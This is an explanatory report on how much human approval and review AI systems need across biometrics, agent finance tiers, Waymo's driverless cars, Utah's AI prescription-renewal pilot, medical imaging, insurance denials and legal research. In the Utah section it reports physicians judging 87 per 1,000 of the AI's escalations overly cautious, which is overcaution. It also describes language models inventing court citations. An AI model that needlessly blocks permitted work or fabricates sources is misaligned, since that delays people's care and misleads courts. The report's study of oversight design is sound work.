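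The Act does require approval for one kind of action. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. These two people can work for different organisations, and one can be the system's operator, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Checking that someone is who they claim to be, such as to unlock a phone, doesn't count as remote identification.

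If each person rejects 80% of false matches and their errors are independent, the pair stops 96%. If each rejects only 13.6%, the detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, the pair stops 25%. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may add less, so it matters that the two work separately. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

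These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The GDPR's limits on significant decisions made solely by machines still apply.

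### A voluntary rule for each action

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) starts from the action instead. Its companion report on agents advises organisations to match human intervention to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. It cites four triggers for approval from IMDA's framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Unusual behaviour could mean that an agent that normally pays two refunds an hour suddenly pays 50.

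OpenAI applies such grading to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

The Act and the Singapore principle can lead to different results for the same agent. Deleting a company's customer database is irreversible, so the Singapore principle calls for approval, but the Act doesn't treat the agent as high-risk unless it serves a listed use. A bank can recalculate a credit score, but the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because of how it can affect the applicant. An organisation that grades actions should therefore consider both whether the software could undo a mistake and whether the person affected could recover from it.

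Bengio and colleagues go further than the Act on how to stop an agent. They recommend putting the controls outside the agent's reasoning, where it can't tamper with them, and offering milder options than a shutdown, such as slowing the agent down. They also want people to be able to reverse what the agent has done. If an employee stops an agent after it has issued 300 wrong refunds, for example, the company still has to recover the money.

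More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies, contributed to the Consensus. But it is a scientific document, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

### Finance: checking that approvals are real

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* combines both approaches. It proposes describing each agent by its degree of autonomy, its business context, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it, and it defines five tiers of autonomy.

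| Tier | What the agent does | If it can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | A person is already doing the task | Summarises a company's earnings call |
| T1 | Helps with one action when a person asks | The person carries on | Drafts an email to a client about a fee |
| T2 | Does a task in several steps, with approval for every material action | The person carries on | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each change to the bank's records |
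| T3 | Does the whole task, asking for help when unsure or when it meets a defined hazard | A person takes over after a handoff | Closes low-risk alerts about suspicious trades and escalates others |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval | The software moves to a safe state | Accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds |

The tier alone doesn't determine the risk. The paper also sorts actions into twelve classes, including reading data, moving money, filing reports with regulators, changing permissions and creating other agents. An agent that reads data without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, if judged by the action alone. Sensitive data can change that, so each description has to record the data's sensitivity separately.

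A bank can claim T2 only if its records of review times, edits and rejections show that people consider the proposals. Having an approval button in the software isn't enough. It also helps to record whether the prompt named the specific account or document that would change. If people approve by reflex, the agent belongs in T3, whatever the settings are.

None of these signs is conclusive. A good agent gives reviewers little to edit or reject, and someone who opens a request and leaves the desk for ten minutes will appear to have spent that time studying it. Planted errors are better evidence, and the bank can intercept any that a reviewer approves before they take effect. If two loan officers each approve 98% of an agent's proposals, but one stops 17 of 20 planted errors and the other stops three, the test shows a difference in how well they catch errors that their approval rates don't.

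Moving an agent to a higher tier doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. The paper argues that a T4 agent with well-tested limits may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is slow and inattentive. Nobody can review a card payment in milliseconds, so a bank has to rely on limits such as a maximum amount. The paper is a working draft, and it leaves banks and their regulators to decide which controls are enough.

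### Driving: when waiting is dangerous

An approval gate works only if the agent can safely wait for an answer. A refund can wait overnight. But a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 58 metres in two seconds, and stopping in a freeway lane to wait could cause a crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, therefore can't have a person approve each lane change, however many people it employs.

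Waymo's remote staff answer questions instead. *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a car in a confusing situation can contact an employee, who might indicate which lanes are closed or suggest a path. The car's software takes the suggestion into account but still controls the driving. The employee is handling an escalation, and the car has to be able to drive or stop safely without her.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

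California limited where the cars could drive instead of requiring approvals that nobody could have given in time. An advantage of regulating by industry is that an agency with authority over driverless cars can prohibit a whole class of actions at once. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, but that average covers all roads, so it is weak evidence about safety at construction closures.

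Even Waymo's 270 million miles are a short record by the car industry's standards. An architect of driver-assistance systems interviewed by Bosch and colleagues aims for one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this on the road would take about 300 million hours without a failure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's miles amount to about 11 million hours. Regulators can't wait for such proof, so they have to limit the conditions in which cars operate and tighten the limits after incidents.

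### Settings for six actions

In the table below, "in force" marks a rule or restriction that already applies, and "from 2027" marks an AI Act duty that starts on 2 December 2027. Entries without either label are illustrations, not legal requirements or tested standards.

| Action | Approval density | Audit rate | Reviewer's qualification | Time per approval | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
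| Shop pays a $60 refund | 10%, after a good record | 5% | Trained clerk | 2 minutes | Shift manager can pause refunds |
| Hospital moves a routine appointment | 0% | 2% | Scheduling clerk | None needed | Scheduling manager can pause the agent |
| Bank pays a supplier $50,000 | 100% | 10% | Finance manager who didn't request the payment | 10 minutes, including a call to the supplier | Any finance manager can block the agent's access |
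| EU lender automatically refuses a consumer loan | 0%. In force: a person must review the refusal if the applicant asks | 10%, plus a monthly comparison of refusals | Loan officer who can reverse the refusal | 20 minutes per requested review | From 2027: overseer can stop the scoring system |
| EU stadium acts on a remote face match, where the law allows it | From 2027: 100%, by two people | 10% | From 2027: competence, training and authority | 3 minutes each | From 2027: overseer can stop the system |
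| Waymo car changes lanes | 0% | Every crash, plus 1% of trips | Road-safety engineer | No time to approve | In force: California bars the driverless cars from freeways |

The loan entry assumes that the GDPR's exception for contracts or consent applies. If none of the GDPR's exceptions applies, the density rises to 100%, and the lender still needs the monthly comparison.

The time allowed has to match the number of requests. If the bank makes 40 such payments a day, spending ten minutes on each takes a finance manager 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the number doubles and the bank doesn't add a second manager, the manager will have only five minutes for each payment and will probably drop the call to the supplier before any other check.

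## How much human review does healthcare need?

Medical work ranges from tidying up visit notes to choosing a cancer treatment, so a single level of human approval would suit little of it. Utah is testing how to lower that level for one task. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by the company Doctronic. At first, a doctor approves every renewal. If the system does well, doctors will check each renewal only after it reaches the pharmacy, and later they will check only a sample.

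Renewing a prescription carries moderate risk. A clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, but the patient's health may have changed since then. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds such changes when he sees patients after six months, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

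The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Despite the word "draft", both sides signed it in October 2025. The office is a state agency that can temporarily suspend certain state rules so a company can test a product.

A patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that were due.

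The AI then applies clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it prepares a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the answers conflict, a physician decides. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and either the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician. Each renewal costs the patient $4.

The agreement lists 192 medicines, from melatonin and vitamin E to blood thinners such as rivaroxaban, which could cause dangerous bleeding if wrongly renewed. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital. The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

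The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy added in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That matters because Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidneys have got worse since. The office reasoned that full medical records would add only modest safety once the riskiest drugs were off the list. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use. The office itself proposed that patients on three drugs that prevent clots should have current laboratory results on file before a renewal.

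Researchers who criticised the trial in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August pointed out that the AI can't escalate a case based on a test result it never receives, Nonalgorithmic reports. The office decided not to require access to records, because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary-care provider and might lose the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

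### From every renewal to a sample

Published accounts of the review plan conflict. Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and then 10% of the rest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% as the share reviewed in the second phase. The signed agreement instead sets the first phase at 250 patients overall and requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients.

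After signing, the state changed how it applies the first number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the trial used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions. The office must still approve each move to the next phase. The document lists no change to the second phase, so the 10% figure applies to the third.

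| Phase | Cases covered | Approved before issue | Audited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | 100% | None needed |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Escalated cases only | 100% |
| 3 | All later cases | Escalated cases only | 5–10% each month |

Counting by group is much safer than the original rule, under which 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets could have ended the need for prior approval of blood thinners, even if no doctor had yet seen the AI handle them. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to approve 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves phase one.

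Even so, 250 correct renewals are compatible with an error rate of 1.2%, by the rule of three. The third phase would also be slow to reveal a rare danger. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and doctors audit 5% of renewals and recognise 80% of the errors they see. On average, the AI would issue 25,000 renewals, 25 of them seriously wrong, before an audit caught one. Auditing a fixed percentage each month is therefore a weak safeguard for the riskier drugs unless the state also tracks hospital visits and pharmacists' objections.

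### What Doctronic's doctors found

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests to make them easier to compare, but the actual sample was small.

| Result | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First physician agreed with the renewal | 91% of 720 | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of 720 | 698 |
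| AI escalated the request | 28% | 280 |
| Physician judged the escalation overly cautious | 31% of 280 | 87 |

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. When the first physician didn't approve one, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the 655 approved renewals didn't get a second review. A second review might have found some that the first physician should have questioned, and the 97% doesn't account for that possibility.

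The physicians also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't uncover it, both doctors could approve the renewal in good faith. Because they were checking the AI's recommendation, automation bias may also have made them more willing to agree, as it did in the experiment with 457 clinicians. Doctronic could measure this bias by planting errors.

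The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests the AI's recommendations fall within the normal range of medical opinion. But agreement is an imprecise measure of safety, because ordinary disagreement between doctors could easily hide a 1% rate of dangerous errors.

For its newer pilots that start treatments, the office requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI before prior review stops. A system with Doctronic's results would fail that test if agreement were measured against the first physician's judgement (91%), but pass if agreement with either physician counted (97%). The choice of measure could therefore decide when approvals end. A regulator should choose the measure before seeing the results, and the first physician's independent view is the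 better choice.

The 87 overly cautious escalations took up doctors' time and made patients wait. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. But looser rules might also let through some of the 193 requests that doctors thought the AI was right to escalate. The office called the caution "appropriate and welcome" and was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

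From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. That share is far below the 72% in the earlier results, but the two figures probably measure different things, since a patient can give up or fail the identity check before the AI makes any recommendation.

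In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. That is a little over 2% if doctors reviewed every completed renewal. These 13 cases are the best available evidence of what prior approval achieves, because nobody would have stopped them beforehand in phase two. Doctronic also reports no adverse events, but doctors were approving the renewals, so this isn't evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

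### The medical board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board's members had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

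The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that physicians were approving every renewal, and that the state could cancel the trial at any time. The department invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

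That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, because the trial is designed to remove the safeguard the officials relied on. The American College of Physicians made a more precise demand, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. Until then, patients could keep using the service, with doctors approving each renewal.

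The board's description of ordinary care is also somewhat idealised. The office noted in its May memo that in many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than that doctor. Still, the office concedes that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which is what the trial covers.

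The two sides have since set up a joint working group. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that physicians were still reviewing all refills in July and that the company expected to automate them soon. The trial was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and any extension needs a new decision by the office. In November, Nonalgorithmic reported that the service was available and that the state was only then reviewing the company's figures, with help from ten volunteer clinicians.

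### Federal rules for medical AI

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the FDA widened this exemption in practice by announcing that it would generally not enforce device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation.

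The exemption therefore depends on a human in the loop. It fits phase one of the Utah trial better than the later phases, in which no professional sees most renewals before the patient gets the drug. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

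The question is more pressing for a second company, Nolla Health, whose AI issues initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels in Utah. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, who asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. Under the plan the article describes, a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

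Acne cream is a sensible place to start because the wrong cream usually causes irritation that ends when the patient stops using it. The pilot excludes tablets, severe acne, and patients who are pregnant or under 18. If a severe adverse event occurs, the state's rules require physicians to go back to reviewing every case.

### Reading scans

Some image-reading systems already work without a doctor's approval. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic receive an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. Michael Abràmoff led the trial behind the authorisation, in which the system detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

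An AI system that misses 13% of cases can still find more disease than referral to specialists, because many people with diabetes never have the eye examination. A later American trial, led by Risa Wolf, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group had the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. If 100 people had the disease and were examined at these rates, the AI test would find about 87 of them, while specialists would find at most 22 because they would see only 22.

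The comparison combines results from different age groups, and some of the others might have seen a specialist later. It still shows why requiring a specialist to approve each result could do harm where specialists are scarce. The task is also unusually suitable for automation because it involves answering one question about one kind of image, a positive result leads to an examination by a human, and a missed case can be caught a year later.

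Chest X-rays are harder because they can show many different diseases. A system called ChestLink has had European approval since 2022 to report normal X-rays without a radiologist and leave the rest to people. A 2023 Danish study led by Louis Plesner tested a similar use of AI on X-rays from 1,529 patients. The AI cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, so radiologists would have had 130 fewer to read, or about 8.5% of the total.

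The AI missed ten abnormalities among the 130 X-rays it cleared, which is a high proportion, although the radiologists' original reports had missed far more of the abnormal cases overall. Nearly three-quarters of the patients had abnormal X-rays, so the AI had few normal ones to clear. In a group of mostly healthy people, it would save more work and a smaller share of the cleared X-rays would be abnormal. A hospital needs to test such a system on its own patients before letting it report alone.

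The strongest trial of reduced review is MASAI, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the usual way, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10.

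| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Radiologists' readings | Baseline | 44% fewer |

The second row matters most because finding more cancers at screening could mean finding harmless ones, whereas a cancer that appears between screenings is often one that the radiologists missed. The lower rate of missed cancers with AI could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the new method was not meaningfully worse. MASAI supports moving radiologists' time from low-risk to high-risk images, but it doesn't support removing radiologists, because at least one still read every mammogram.

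### Notes and messages

An AI that drafts a note from a recorded appointment poses less immediate danger. Doctors normally sign each note, so the approval density is 100%, and they can check the draft against their own memory of the appointment. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of two products cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10%, while the other made no clear difference. The doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes.

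Quick approval suits this work, but the parts that affect treatment need more care. A clumsy sentence about a patient's holiday does no harm, but an incorrectly recorded allergy could mislead the next doctor or an agent that uses the record to renew a prescription. The software could ask the doctor to confirm drugs, doses and allergies separately.

Replies to patients carry more risk because a patient may act on them at once. In a study led by Shan Chen, cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's draft replies to simulated patient questions and judged that about 7% could cause severe harm if sent unedited. GPT-4 is an old model, but reviewers may be no more attentive now than they were then. In a 2025 simulation led by Joshua Biro, 20 primary-care doctors handled patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors planted by the researchers. Only one doctor dealt with all four correctly,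 and doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

Since January 2025, California has required AI-generated messages about a patient's health to disclose that AI wrote them and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. This gives clinics a reason to have someone review replies, but if the reviewer rushes, the patient could get a poorly checked message with no warning that AI wrote it. Clinics could let AI answer questions about parking or opening hours without review and give clinicians enough time to review messages about symptoms.

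### Diagnosis and treatment

Choosing a treatment combines the hardest parts of the other tasks, because the AI has to gather the facts, work out what is wrong and propose something that may be difficult to reverse. In the earlier trial with 50 doctors, clinicians had gathered the facts before GPT-4 saw the cases.

Google tested a way for an AI to do that first part while a doctor kept the decision. In its 2025 study, a version of its medical system AMIE interviewed patients but had to avoid giving individual medical advice. It then wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary-care doctor later reviewed and edited these, and had to approve anything sent to the patient. In 60 simulated consultations, the AI gathered information and proposed plans better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restrictions,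 and the final decisions were also better.

The approval density for medical advice in this design is 100%, but the doctor saves time by not having to be present for the interview. The human clinicians, however, were probably at a disadvantage because they weren't used to interviewing people without advising them. The patients were also actors, who knew from the script what was wrong. A real patient may not mention a crucial symptom such as shortness of breath, and a doctor who only reads the summary can't notice it.

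Doctors should approve new diagnoses, and any treatment that could do serious or lasting harm, until trials with real patients show that this is unnecessary. Exceptions can begin with cases like the acne pilot, which combines a narrow condition, a short list of mild treatments and an easy way to reach a doctor.

### Denying insurance cover

When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient may go without it. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A similar law in Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials individually. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover many older Americans, also require a suitable professional to review denials based on medical necessity.

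These rules leave insurers free to automate approvals. Suppose an AI approves 900 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 100 to a physician. The approval density is only 10%, but a physician decides every case in which a patient might lose treatment. It makes sense to review denials more closely than approvals because a wrong denial can harm the patient's health, whereas a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money.

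Requiring a doctor's signature may not ensure a careful review. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was a simple payment check for routine tests. Regulators could detect reviews this short by requiring insurers to report how long reviews take.

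Evidence about denials comes more from records than from trials. The health research organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage's prior authorisation denials in 2023, and that insurers overturned 82% of those appealed. People probably appeal the weakest denials, so mistakes may be less common among the other 88%. But a right to appeal clearly doesn't protect everyone, which is a good reason to require careful review before a denial.

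### Delay, error and consent

Utah's main argument for automation is that people are harmed when they run out of medicine. The office cites an estimate that links not taking medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Utah pharmacists can also supply many medicines for 30 days without a doctor's authorisation, so a short wait for approval may not leave a patient without pills.

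Suppose 20 of every 1,000 AI renewals are inappropriate, and one of those 20 would injure someone. A doctor who stops 80% of the inappropriate renewals prevents 0.8 injuries on average. Suppose also that one in 200 patients who miss doses while waiting for the doctor is injured as a result. If 100 patients miss doses, the delay causes 0.5 injuries, so the review still prevents more injuries than it causes. If 400 patients miss doses, the delay causes two injuries, and the review does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they show that a time limit on reviews can matter as much as the share of renewals reviewed.

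Doctronic's patients already get most of the convenience while a doctor approves each renewal. They can apply at night, in several languages and without an appointment. But the company has a financial reason to end approvals. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each renewal, the review costs $5, more than the patient's $4 fee. The state could keep approvals for blood thinners and other risky drugs, where an extra dollar or two is easy to justify, and audit the rest.

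A patient's consent can justify less review when she understands the risk and has a real alternative. Someone with stable blood pressure and a regular doctor might reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of error to avoid a day off work. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and to let them ask for a physician. But consent is a weaker justification when a patient has no doctor and must choose between the AI and no medicine, or when she doesn't know that the system can't see her blood tests.

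The other terms a patient agrees to also matter. Doctronic's terms once excluded liability for malpractice and limited most claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals, and it now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. A patient can sensibly accept an automated renewal, but she shouldn't have to give up the right to compensation to get one.

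In other cases, a patient's consent is little help in deciding how much human review is needed. A woman having a mammogram can't judge whether a risk score of 9 needs a second radiologist, so the screening programme has to decide from trials such as MASAI. Someone who signed up for health insurance hasn't agreed to let an AI refuse to cover her surgery. Patients can also ask for more review, and a clinic that offers automated care should keep enough doctors available to provide it.

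## How much human review does legal work need?

When an American lawyer files a document in court, she signs it and becomes answerable for having checked it. Some of the riskiest legal work therefore already requires human approval. Courts accept much lighter checks when lawyers sort hundreds of thousands of documents. In 2025, an English regulator authorised a law firm whose AI prepares debt claims and whose founder plans to check only a sample of the AI's work.

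### Why the duty to check is personal

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that most US states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The duty of competence requires a lawyer to understand what a tool can and can't do. The duty of confidentiality requires her to get the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what people type. Managers must supervise how their staff use AI. Under the duty of candour, a lawyer must not make a false statement of law to a court and must correct any she has already made.

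According to the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. But if she checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, up to 5.8% of the rest could still be wrong, or about 116 in a set of 2,000. She could reasonably use the summaries to estimate how many contracts end next year, but she should read the original before telling a client that a particular contract lets the supplier withdraw.

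Court filings leave less room for delegation. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, the person who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer can't delegate this responsibility, even to a partner in her own firm. The rule now usually makes the firm share the penalty, but the signer is still responsible for research done by an associate or an AI agent.

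Newer rules mostly spell out the same duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 court rule under which filings must verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". In England, the Bar Council's guidance for barristers, updated in November 2025, says that using reliable AI tools is not inherently improper if the barrister understands them and uses them responsibly, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). An English immigration tribunal was sterner in *Munir* (2026). It warned that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI will probably be referred to their regulator, and that uploading confidential documents to open AI tools is a matter for the data-protection authority, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

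Clients can also damage their own cases by discussing them with chatbots. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York has ruled that these conversations are not privileged, so an opponent may be able to obtain them as evidence. Checking the chatbot's answer afterwards does not make the conversation confidential again.

### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, including their names and dates. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of cases in which someone relied on such material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes only cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. The database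 therefore leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

The number of cases may be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he largely credits better AI tools. Part of the recent drop is probably due to delays in finding decisions. The database has grown by 150 cases in about six weeks, from the 2,184 that the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) recorded in October. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were older decisions.

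Courts have punished lawyers in several ways:

- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.
- A federal judge barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs over fictitious citations in three filings (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* has the details).
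- An Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) believes is a Canadian record.
- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that he was also referred to the state bar.

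These cases show that requiring a signature doesn't ensure that anyone has read the filing. Some lawyers failed even after a warning. Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, describes a legal team that was caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake ones. The cases can't give a detection rate for lawyers, because nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

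In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a filing with invented quotations that a law firm's training and written policies didn't prevent. The lawyer who filed it chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that the quotations were invented, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct the filing's errors about the court decisions. The court fined him $2,500 personally but didn't fine the firm.

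The decisions he cited were real, which makes this kind of error harder to catch. A program can check within seconds whether every decision cited in a brief exists, so a person shouldn't have to. Finding out whether a decision supports the argument requires reading it, and this is where a lawyer's time is most useful. At ten minutes per decision, checking a brief that cites 30 decisions would take five hours.

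Rules aimed at lawyers also miss many of the people who file fabricated citations. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in the United Kingdom. It provisionally classes 64% of them under people and companies without a lawyer, and 18% under lawyers and their firms. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. Someone who can't afford a lawyer usually can't afford a legal database either, so telling them to verify their citations may not help much.

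### How accurate are legal AI tools?

Many legal research tools search a database of real decisions before they answer, which should reduce made-up answers. A Stanford-led team tested leading products in 2024 and reported in 2025 that they gave wrong or misleadingly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of questions, depending on the product. At the 17% rate, a lawyer who relied on ten unchecked answers would have an 84% chance of repeating at least one error, if the errors were independent.

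Later tests were more favourable to AI, though they measured different things. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compared legal AI tools with lawyers in February 2025. The best tool scored 95% on questions about a document, well above the lawyers. But on redlining, which means proposing and checking changes to a contract, the lawyers scored 80% and the best tool 65%. In October 2025, Vals AI tested legal research. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Companies volunteered their products for these tests, so typical products may have been worse.

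Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores likely understate what current tools can do. They are also weak evidence of how much a lawyer's review adds. If a lawyer working alone gets 69% and the AI gets 78%, asking her to redo the research could introduce more mistakes than it removes. She can still help by checking the sources the AI cites, which is narrower and easier than answering the question from scratch.

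### Checking by sample in document review

In a large lawsuit, each side must search its files and hand over the documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers once did this by reading everything or searching for keywords. With technology-assisted review, they label some documents as relevant or not, and software learns from those labels to classify the rest. A federal judge in New York approved the method in 2012, and an English court did so in 2016.

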